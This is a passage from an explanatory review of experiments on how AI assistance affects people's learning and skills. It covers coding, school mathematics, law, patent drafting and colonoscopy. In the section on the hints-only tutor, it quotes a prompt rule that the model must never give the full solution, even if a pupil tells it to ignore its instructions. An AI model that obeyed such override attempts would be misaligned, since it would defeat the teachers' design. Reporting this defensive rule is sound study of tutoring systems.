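The main practical objection to forcing is that people will stop using tools that slow them down. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, that users typically abandon demanding systems in consumer products and routine decisions, even when the demands improve their choices. He expects professionals to be more tolerant of them when the stakes are high.

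The meal-planning experiment cannot test this prediction, because its participants were paid to finish and had no other tool to use. Many Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid approval prompts, which supports the prediction. Similarly, an employee whose office software makes her wait can open a different chatbot.

Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In their experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on those questions but lowered it by perhaps five on the rest, so the effects nearly cancelled out. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about one error in every 100 cases and cause about five. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least five times as much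 harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true for a large loan but is unlikely to be for the wording of an email.

It is hard to choose which cases should require a first opinion. The stakes are often clear in advance, so a lender could require one for every loan above a certain size. The AI's mistakes are harder to predict. Its uncertainty can signal a mistake, but the AI is sometimes confident when it is wrong. In the meal-planning experiment, telling people that the AI was unsure worked no better than a plain explanation, so the software would probably also have to make them stop and give their own answer.

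Competence is harder to use as a criterion. Inexperienced people may need protection most, as the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did when the AI's suggestions were wrong. But a first answer is useful as a check only if the person is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. A new analyst who has never heard of lease liabilities will not notice that the AI has left them out, even if she decides first. An explanation without a recommendation would help her more, because it would give her the missing fact and leave her to apply it. An experienced colleague might learn nothing from that explanation but catch the error by deciding first.

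An organisation could find out where forcing helps by recording people's first answers, the AI's answers and the outcomes. After a year, the lender would know which kinds of loan its analysts judged correctly when the AI did not, and could stop requiring a first answer for other kinds. It would still have this record after those analysts left. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

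## Help that explains instead of answering: a coding trial and a school trial

In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned most when the AI supplied a fact and left them to work out the answer, but they spent only a few minutes on quiz questions about food. Researchers have since tested similar help on harder material. In one trial, software developers learned a new tool with or without a chat assistant. In another, secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave answers, one that gave only hints, or no chatbot.

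### Fifty-two developers learn a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library, or package of ready-made code, for writing programs that work on one task while waiting for another to finish. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

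Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had short explanations of the concepts involved and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The researchers told participants to expect a quiz afterward but also to work as fast as they could, and paid everyone the same fee.

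Nobody could use AI for the quiz, which asked people to find errors, read code and explain concepts. The developers who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and the others about 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, but everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

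The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Screen recordings suggest this may be because developers with AI ran into fewer errors during the tasks, with a median of one compared with three for those without AI. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and to fix those, developers had to learn concepts that the quiz later tested.

### Six ways of using the assistant

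Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six usage patterns.

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
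| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

In both the first and fourth patterns, people began by having the AI write the code. Those in the first pattern stopped once the code worked. The two people in the fourth went on to ask questions about it. They took about four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high.

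Suppose the assistant's solution opens a "nursery", Trio's name for a block of code that starts several tasks and waits for them all to finish. A developer can paste it in, see that the timer works and move on. If she asks why the nursery is there and what would happen without it, she learns a rule that applies to other programs and has a working example to check it against. People who typed out the AI's code by hand spent longer with it but did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

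Going back and forth with the AI was not enough either. The people who kept asking it to fix their code sent between 5 and 15 messages, took the longest and scored the lowest. Each round gave them a fix without an explanation.

Developers who followed the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, weighted by group size, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI. Asking for explanations was therefore associated with avoiding the loss, but not with learning more than the developers without AI did from the instructions and a web search.

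These comparisons involve very few people, and the 86% is the average of just two developers' scores. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so, as with the BCG consultants, the high scorers may have known more to begin with. Those who cared only about the fee also had good reason to paste the assistant's code. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the differences in learning. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the details, so their choices may have depended partly on the instruction to hurry, not only on ability.

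### A school trial that assigned the type of help

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who gets which kind of help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did so with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The school had already assigned pupils to classes at random, and the researchers then randomly assigned about fifty classes to three conditions, within the limits of the timetable.

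The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. One group practised with their textbook and notes. A second also had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor that ran on the same model but gave hints. Both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

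| | Textbook and notes | Open chatbot | Hints-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Each chatbot score in the table is the textbook group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect. Relative to the textbook group, the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% (about five percentage points). The hints-only tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores.

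The tutor thus prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook, even though they solved more than twice as much of the practice work. Pupils with the tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results, and those with the open chatbot did not realise they had done worse. A school that judged the two systems by practice grades or by asking pupils would have concluded that both helped.

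### How the hints-only tutor worked

Bastani and colleagues built each system by writing a prompt, the instructions the model received before the pupil typed anything. The open chatbot's prompt contained the practice problem and directions to help the pupil solve it and to follow the pupil's instructions carefully. If a pupil asked for the answer, the chatbot normally gave it.

The tutor's prompt was much longer. It told the model to ask what the pupil had tried and wait for a reply before helping. The model then had to explain any mistake and give the smallest hint that might be enough, adding more if the pupil was still stuck. It could confirm a correct answer, but had to ask how the pupil had reached it. It was told never to give the full solution, even if the pupil told it to ignore its instructions.

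Teachers also supplied a solution and a list of likely mistakes for each problem. One problem asked for the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have equal slopes, and the slope here is 2/3, so the answer is:

**y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0**

A common mistake is to read the slope as 2, the number in front of x. The prompt instructed the model to point out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope directly. If the pupil had made no progress, the model was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

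The tutor therefore differed from the open chatbot in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had access to the correct ones. When the researchers asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes might have taught pupils bad methods.

The researchers checked this by looking at exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered pupils' practice scores on those problems but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, although the evidence on arithmetic errors is less clear. Pupils also copied simple arithmetic mistakes they should have been able to spot. Bastani and colleagues concluded that most of the harm came from copying answers without working through the problem. If so, more accurate models will not remove that harm. Current models would get nearly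 all of these problems right, which makes copying more rewarding.

Pupils with the tutor sent more messages and spent 13% more time on it. Over the sessions, they more often offered their own attempts or asked for help with a particular step. The design changed how pupils worked, an effect the developers' trial could not show.

Such a tutor would be harder to build for live work. The teachers could write down the solutions because they had set the problems. A lender could do the same for training, using old loans to retailers that have since repaid or gone bankrupt, and could list the mistakes new analysts usually make, such as forgetting store leases. But nobody yet knows the right answer for this week's report, so it can't be put into a prompt, and the analyst's manager wants the report finished.

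### Giving up sooner

Copying answers may also affect how hard people try afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments with 1,222 people that Riva and colleagues describe. Participants worked through a series of problems online, and some could use an assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip a problem but lost nothing by guessing, so the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

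| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by asking for answers. They kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

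They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions to the earlier test and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups would experience a change. But losing a few worked examples is a much smaller change than losing an assistant that answers everything, and may have been less annoying.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who worked without AI. All these groups had similar scores on three easy fraction problems at the start.

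This resembles the result of the school trial, but here people chose what to ask for. The remaining 12% of the AI group, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Neither of these groups had any real help from AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of people who decline it. The three-question test at the start did not detect that difference, and may have missed a similar one between people who ask for hints and people who ask for answers.

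Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After an assistant has answered in seconds, a problem that takes two minutes may feel unreasonably slow. People who have not struggled with a problem and solved it also have less idea of what they can do alone. The experiments did not test either explanation. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiments also cannot show whether people who use AI every day become less persistent in general.

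### When students learned more with AI

AI has also improved learning, sometimes substantially. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard in which students work on problems together and get feedback from the lecturer. Students usually learn more this way than from a traditional lecture. According to Riva and colleagues, 194 undergraduates each had both kinds of lesson, in a crossover design, and learned more in less time with the tutor.

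KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the tutor had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students did the same activities as in class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use there. Like the mathematics tutor in Turkey, the tutor depended on teachers who knew where students go wrong. But it replaced a lesson, whereas the Turkish pupils used AI to practise after theirs. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024), the researchers see its main use as introducing difficult material, so that class time can go to harder problems and group work.

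Students can benefit from an ordinary chatbot too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay on it. All had an introductory text and could use the web. A randomly chosen half could also use generative AI and were given a standard ChatGPT account, which about two-thirds of them used. Everyone then took a test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

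Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their unaided essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although overall essay ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Supervisors' records and students' own reports show that the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most about a third of the 6.7-point gain.

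AI did not shorten the learning session, but students who had it spent a smaller share of the time writing and a larger share reading and searching. That probably accounts for much of the difference from the developers' trial. The developers received a flat fee and instructions to hurry, while the students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and could not leave early. The two groups also had different things to learn. People can remember a chatbot's explanation of how carbon capture works, but they learn to find errors in code largely by doing it.

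Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to classify students' conversations with the AI. About half of these students worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and about a third had it do the work. On the first day, the second group wrote much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their essays were no better. The two groups differed less clearly on the test. After a week, the first group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than students without AI and the second scored 0.19 higher, and neither difference was statistically significant on its own. As in the developers' trial, students had chosen their own approach.

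Outside an experiment, people often use AI to finish sooner. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, while scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among pupils who did their homework unusually quickly and well, which suggests that they were having AI do it for them.

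Contractor and Reyes pooled their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates vary widely, and the one for the open chatbot in Turkey is negative. Many of the gains come from systems that teachers or researchers had set up to coach, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when an employer just gives staff a chatbot. The same models can be used either way. In a separate trial with lawyers, the result depended on which stage of the work was done with AI.

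Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not mean wider use of AI will raise learning overall, because people who save time may spend it on something else. The lender's analyst may end up knowing more about retailers than before if she spends the afternoon she saves reading the notes to the accounts, but probably not if she starts another report in the same way.

### Study and learning modes

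AI companies now offer everyone something like the hints-only tutor. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), the mode works through a problem in steps and asks questions suited to the user's aim and level. Google's Gemini has a similar feature, Guided Learning, which *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes as explaining ideas gradually and checking the user's understanding. Claude has a learning mode, and Claude Code offers "Learning" and "Explanatory" modes for programmers.

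OpenAI built study mode with the same technique as Bastani and colleagues, by writing instructions with teachers and education specialists. In *Introducing study mode*, it said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. A general product can't include a teacher's solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem a user might bring, so the school trial's results don't necessarily apply to study mode.

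OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes the company's own randomised trial of study mode, in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. It says the analysis is still under way. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* points out that there was no such gain in neuroscience. Durham's reviewer is also suspicious of OpenAI's response, which was to propose a new way to measure learning.

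The more serious limitation is that OpenAI compared two versions of study mode against no AI, but not against ordinary ChatGPT. The microeconomics result is encouraging evidence that students can learn with study mode, but it cannot show that they learn more than they would by asking the standard chatbot for explanations, the way many of the Middlebury students did.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people turn these modes on or how long they leave them on. At launch, users could switch study mode off at any time, and parents and administrators could not prevent it, according to The Verge Today. The standard version is always available, and Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team agrees it tends to work as an "answer machine".

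People sometimes choose explanations without a special mode. Asking for explanations was the most common use of ChatGPT at Middlebury, and 21 of the 25 developers whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could analyse asked for at least one. But most of Liu and colleagues' participants wanted answers, and even a clear instruction may not stop people from getting them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, after a stricter warning. An employer who wants trainees to learn from hints would therefore have to make the hint mode hard to leave, or give trainees enough time that they have less reason to leave it.

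## Which stage of the work gets AI: two trials with lawyers

An employer can also leave the chatbot as it is but let staff use it only at certain stages of a project. Legal work suits this approach because it comes in stages. A lawyer works out what the law is, applies it to the client's situation, and then polishes the text. One trial let law students use AI at some of these stages but not others. Another gave patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months and then tested them without it.

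### The Minnesota trial

In the autumn of 2025, Nicholas Bednar, Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota Law School gave about 100 second- and third-year students a three-hour assignment. The researchers predicted, in a hypothesis registered in advance, that students who had used AI to digest the law would do worse when they had to apply it alone.

| Task, in order | What students did | AI group | Comparison group |
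|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Wrote a memo on the rules in a fixed set of legal materials | AI | No AI |
| Comprehension | Answered multiple-choice questions on the materials | No AI | No AI |
| Application | Wrote a memo applying the rules to a client's problem | No AI | No AI |
| Revision | Improved the second memo | AI | AI |

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that students in the AI group began the synthesis by uploading the materials to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asking it to work out the rules. Their instructions were then to read the sources themselves, check the AI's answer against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear.

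In National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers report that AI raised scores on the synthesis by roughly 50 to 70% and that students who had it finished significantly faster. The students who had used AI also wrote better application memos than the comparison group, although nobody had AI for that task. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early use of AI did not reduce comprehension, as measured by the multiple-choice questions.

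### A better start or a better skill

Schwarcz thinks AI helped students understand the rules, and that they used that understanding in the next task. His evidence is that the AI group's advantage on the application memo disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's synthesis.

Better notes would produce the same pattern. Suppose the materials say a landlord is liable for a broken stair only if the tenant reported it. A student whose synthesis states this condition will probably check the client's story for a report. She may do so because she understands the rule, or only because it is in her notes. Either way she writes a better memo for this client, but she may not have become better at finding the rule in the next set of materials. The multiple-choice scores did not fall, but a rise would have supported Schwarcz's explanation more directly.

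The statistical control also has a weakness, because a student who wrote a strong synthesis alone is probably more able than one who reached the same score with AI. If AI had helped only by improving the synthesis, AI users should have done slightly worse on the application than other students with the same synthesis score. They did about as well, which may mean AI helped in some other way. For instance, they had finished the first task sooner and may have been less tired.

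Minnesota's students may also have learned from the example of the AI's synthesis, a good statement of the rules, whether or not they questioned the AI about it. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing with AI improved more than people who practised alone, but they did no better than people who had only seen an AI-written cover letter that they could not edit.

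A test a week later, with new materials and no notes, would help distinguish between these explanations. The trial had only one assignment and one sitting. Schwarcz says that students will forget most of the law he teaches and that what matters is whether they can learn new law, which the trial did not measure.

The result still fits Gajos and Mamykina's finding about explanations without recommendations. In Minnesota, AI supplied the rules but not the advice to the client, so the students had to work out the advice from the rules. If they had also used AI for the application memo, they would have had much less reason to think about how the rules worked.

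### Why some strong memos got worse

Everyone had AI for the revision. Students with weaker memos generally improved them, but many who had written strong ones made them worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog that discusses the paper, the students' overall ranking did not change, though their scores moved closer together.

Schwarcz's speculative explanation is that students were tired and had only about 20 minutes left. AI can subtly change the meaning of a sentence while making it smoother. For example, it might turn "the landlord is liable only if the tenant reported the stair" into "the landlord is liable for the reported stair", which states the condition as a fact. A tired author may miss the change because she still has the original meaning in her head. Stronger memos can lose more this way because more of their wording is precise.

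Some of the pattern may be due to regression to the mean rather than AI. Scores depend partly on luck, such as a generous grader or a question that happens to suit the student. Students who scored very well on the first version will therefore tend to score a little lower on the second, and those who scored badly will tend to score higher, even if the quality of their work stays the same. All the students revised with AI, so no group revised without it to show how large this effect was.

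The finding about revision is therefore weaker than the finding about synthesis, where access to AI was randomly assigned. The trial also did not compare early AI use with late use, because both groups had AI at the end.

### Three months with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Patent lawyers write the claims that define what an invention's owner can stop others from copying, and they usually learn to do this over several years under a senior colleague.

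*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the trial's design. The researchers gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers access to InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, and the other 43 worked without it until the trial ended. InFlow could rewrite a selected sentence, insert new text, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of an expert or a reader, and look for inconsistencies. The lawyers with access could use it at any stage of their daily work.

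The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention after about ten days and again after about ninety, and only the AI group could use the tool. Everyone then had to redline (correct and comment on) a draft full of errors without AI, which tested what they could do alone. A good reviewer would, for example, strike out a word such as "essential", which can needlessly narrow the owner's rights.

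Two attorneys from another firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on technical accuracy, completeness, clarity, how broadly and flexibly the claims were worded, and whether the patent would hold up in court.

| Task | Who could use AI | Finished it: AI group | Finished it: others | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | AI group | 70 | 35 | 0.34 standard deviations |
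| Draft, day 90 | AI group | 67 | 31 | 0.38 standard deviations |
| Redlining, day 90 | Nobody | 62 | 29 | Seniors 0.45, juniors none on average |

An advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would move a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100. The tool improved the drafts of juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) more than those of seniors, much as novices gained most in a large customer-support rollout. In the redlining, only the seniors in the AI group did better on average than their counterparts who had worked without the tool. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" on this evidence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He thinks only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could use the tool to improve their skills.

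### How certain the difference between juniors and seniors is

Only 24 juniors completed the redlining, and just seven of them had worked without AI. A rough calculation shows how little such a small group can establish. If scores vary about equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them, measured in standard deviations, is approximately:

**√(1/number with AI + 1/number without AI)**

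For 17 juniors with AI and 7 without, this gives a standard error of 0.45, so the 95% margin of error is about 0.9. The trial could therefore have found no average difference among juniors even if they had gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much. For 45 seniors with AI and 22 without, the standard error is 0.26, so the seniors' gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost one standard deviation. Adjusting for differences between firms or graders could narrow these ranges, but not enough to make the result for juniors precise.

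The researchers had hoped for a larger trial. The public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lists a planned maximum of 350 participants and redlining in both rounds. The lawyers did the redlining only at the end, so nobody can check whether a particular junior got better or worse at it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair on average. Juniors' scores were more spread out in the AI group, so the tool may have helped some of them and held others back.

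On average, juniors with AI redlined as well as those who had spent the three months without it, so even taken at face value, the result is not evidence that juniors lost skill. In the developers' trial, by contrast, people who had used AI knew less afterwards. The lawyers did not have to draft without AI at day 90, so juniors may have become worse or better at writing claims alone without the trial detecting it.

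Redlining may have favoured seniors as well. The researchers describe it as close to the judgements senior lawyers normally make without AI, so seniors had more chance to apply anything they had learned. In addition, an AI had written the faulty draft. Seniors who had spent three months correcting InFlow's suggestions may have become better at spotting faults in AI-written text, a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgement.

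Lichtenberg reports that Google made the tool, conducted and funded the study, and employs all six of Autor's co-authors. Google had an obvious interest in finding gains in drafting. It had less to gain from the finding about juniors, so its conflict of interest is less of a reason to doubt that finding, though the finding is no more precise as a result.

### Why seniors might retain more

Different habits could explain the gap. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices were more likely to hand over the task, copy the result and check only its surface. A junior patent lawyer who accepts a suggested claim gets a better draft but doesn't practise the judgement that redlining requires, which a senior lawyer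 exercises when working out why to reject the claim.

But in that study, the ways of working that preserved the experts' understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished. Junior lawyers with billing targets therefore have a good reason to work in ways that teach them less.

### When to switch AI on, and for whom

The two trials had different results for beginners, which may be because they tested different things. After using AI, the Minnesota students, whom Schwarcz considers good stand-ins for first- or second-year lawyers, did better when they then worked without it, but the junior patent lawyers did not. The students applied rules they had just studied, on the same assignment, while the lawyers had to judge an unfamiliar draft after months of ordinary work. Using AI can help a beginner understand one case better without improving her work on the next.

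For a single project, the evidence favours using AI early, to gather and explain the material, as long as the person checks its output against the sources and then does the analysis alone. The lender's analyst could ask AI what the accounting rules require for store leases, check the answer against the rules, and then decide without AI whether the retailer can repay its debts.

Using AI at the end of the project calls for more caution, especially when the draft is already good and the deadline is close. Schwarcz advises against relying on AI when tired or short of time, which is when most people want help with a final draft. The analyst could ask AI to list weaknesses in her report and then make the changes herself, so that AI cannot change her meaning without her noticing. This precaution is reasonable, but neither trial tested it.

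Experience matters more when an employer decides how often people should use AI. Seniors can probably use it at most stages with less risk to their skills, because they can tell when its work is poor. Juniors put their skills at greater risk if they use it for every synthesis, even if each project benefits. Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year students and trains them to use it in later years, though he acknowledges that nobody has data on the long-term effects. The seven-year line between juniors and seniors is only the profession's custom, and the trial does not show that lawyers who reach it are safe from losing skills.

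Reviewing may become the more valuable skill. Current and former lawyers at Google and Meta say experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests (Davis, 2026, *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*). If firms leave more drafting to AI, they will need people who can find faults in a polished draft, and today's juniors will eventually have to do that work.

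Letting juniors write some drafts without AI might take firms little extra time. According to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, the patent lawyers' own reports suggest that AI saved about 10 minutes on a 112-minute task at the first test, and that the saving at ninety days was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The larger drawback would be weaker drafts. A senior colleague would have to correct them, and also explain the corrections if the junior is to learn from them.

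## Practising without the AI: colonoscopy and manual flying

Many people propose that workers who use AI should regularly do the same work without it, as when junior lawyers write some drafts alone. The idea gained support among doctors in 2025, when researchers reported that experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI than they had before they began using it routinely. Aviation has tried this remedy for longer, because pilots have relied on autopilots for decades and regulators worry that pilots are losing the ability to fly by hand.

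### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while drawing the tube back out. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes any she finds. The standard measure of how well she does this is:

**adenoma detection rate = examinations that find at least one adenoma / all examinations**

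An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, so a patient with five counts the same as a patient with one. Patients whose endoscopists have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because a high rate reflects careful inspection of the whole bowel. But the rate also depends on the patients, because older people and men have more adenomas. And nobody knows how many growths an examination missed.

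AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. At Zhou's hospital, Stanford, a three-month trial found no significant difference, and the unit stopped using the system. Many of the extra growths that AI finds are tiny. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer.

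### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the system switched on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, to allow for the endoscopists getting used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

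Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they did so in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed without it (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), which was also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance.

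A trial that began after AI was introduced would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and shown a gain of nearly three percentage points. Yet the same endoscopists had found more before they had AI than they did with it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in earlier trials. Zhou finds the suggestion hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial had already used AI.

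The missed growths may mostly have been the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and the endoscopists found six cancers before AI and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a drop in detection that matters to patients.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The comparison shows that unaided detection was lower after AI arrived. To attribute the fall to AI, one would also need to know what would have happened without it. A group of similar centres that never adopted AI would provide an estimate:

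**effect of AI = change at centres with AI − change at centres without AI**

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group, so seasonal changes and other trends could also explain the fall in detection, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. If detection at comparison centres had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same winter, for example, AI would account for only three of the six points.

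The patients also changed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for differences they had recorded, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. That reason affects how likely a patient is to have adenomas.

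Workload is a more complicated objection. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists may therefore have replaced screening colonoscopies with diagnostic ones, so their total workload may have risen by less than the number of diagnostic examinations. The time they spent inspecting each bowel would help show whether they were rushing, but the researchers did not have that data.

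Detection fell at all four centres, and it fell most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, at the two that started with the highest rates. Regression to the mean, which may also have affected the law students' revised memos, could explain some of the difference between centres. It could explain the overall fall only if detection across the group as a whole was unusually high in the months before AI.

Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively while they wait for the AI's box to appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. A patient examined without AI is worse off either way, but the remedy differs, because an endoscopist who has got used to searching less may only need a reminder to search actively again.

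### Results from Japan, Norway and Kraków

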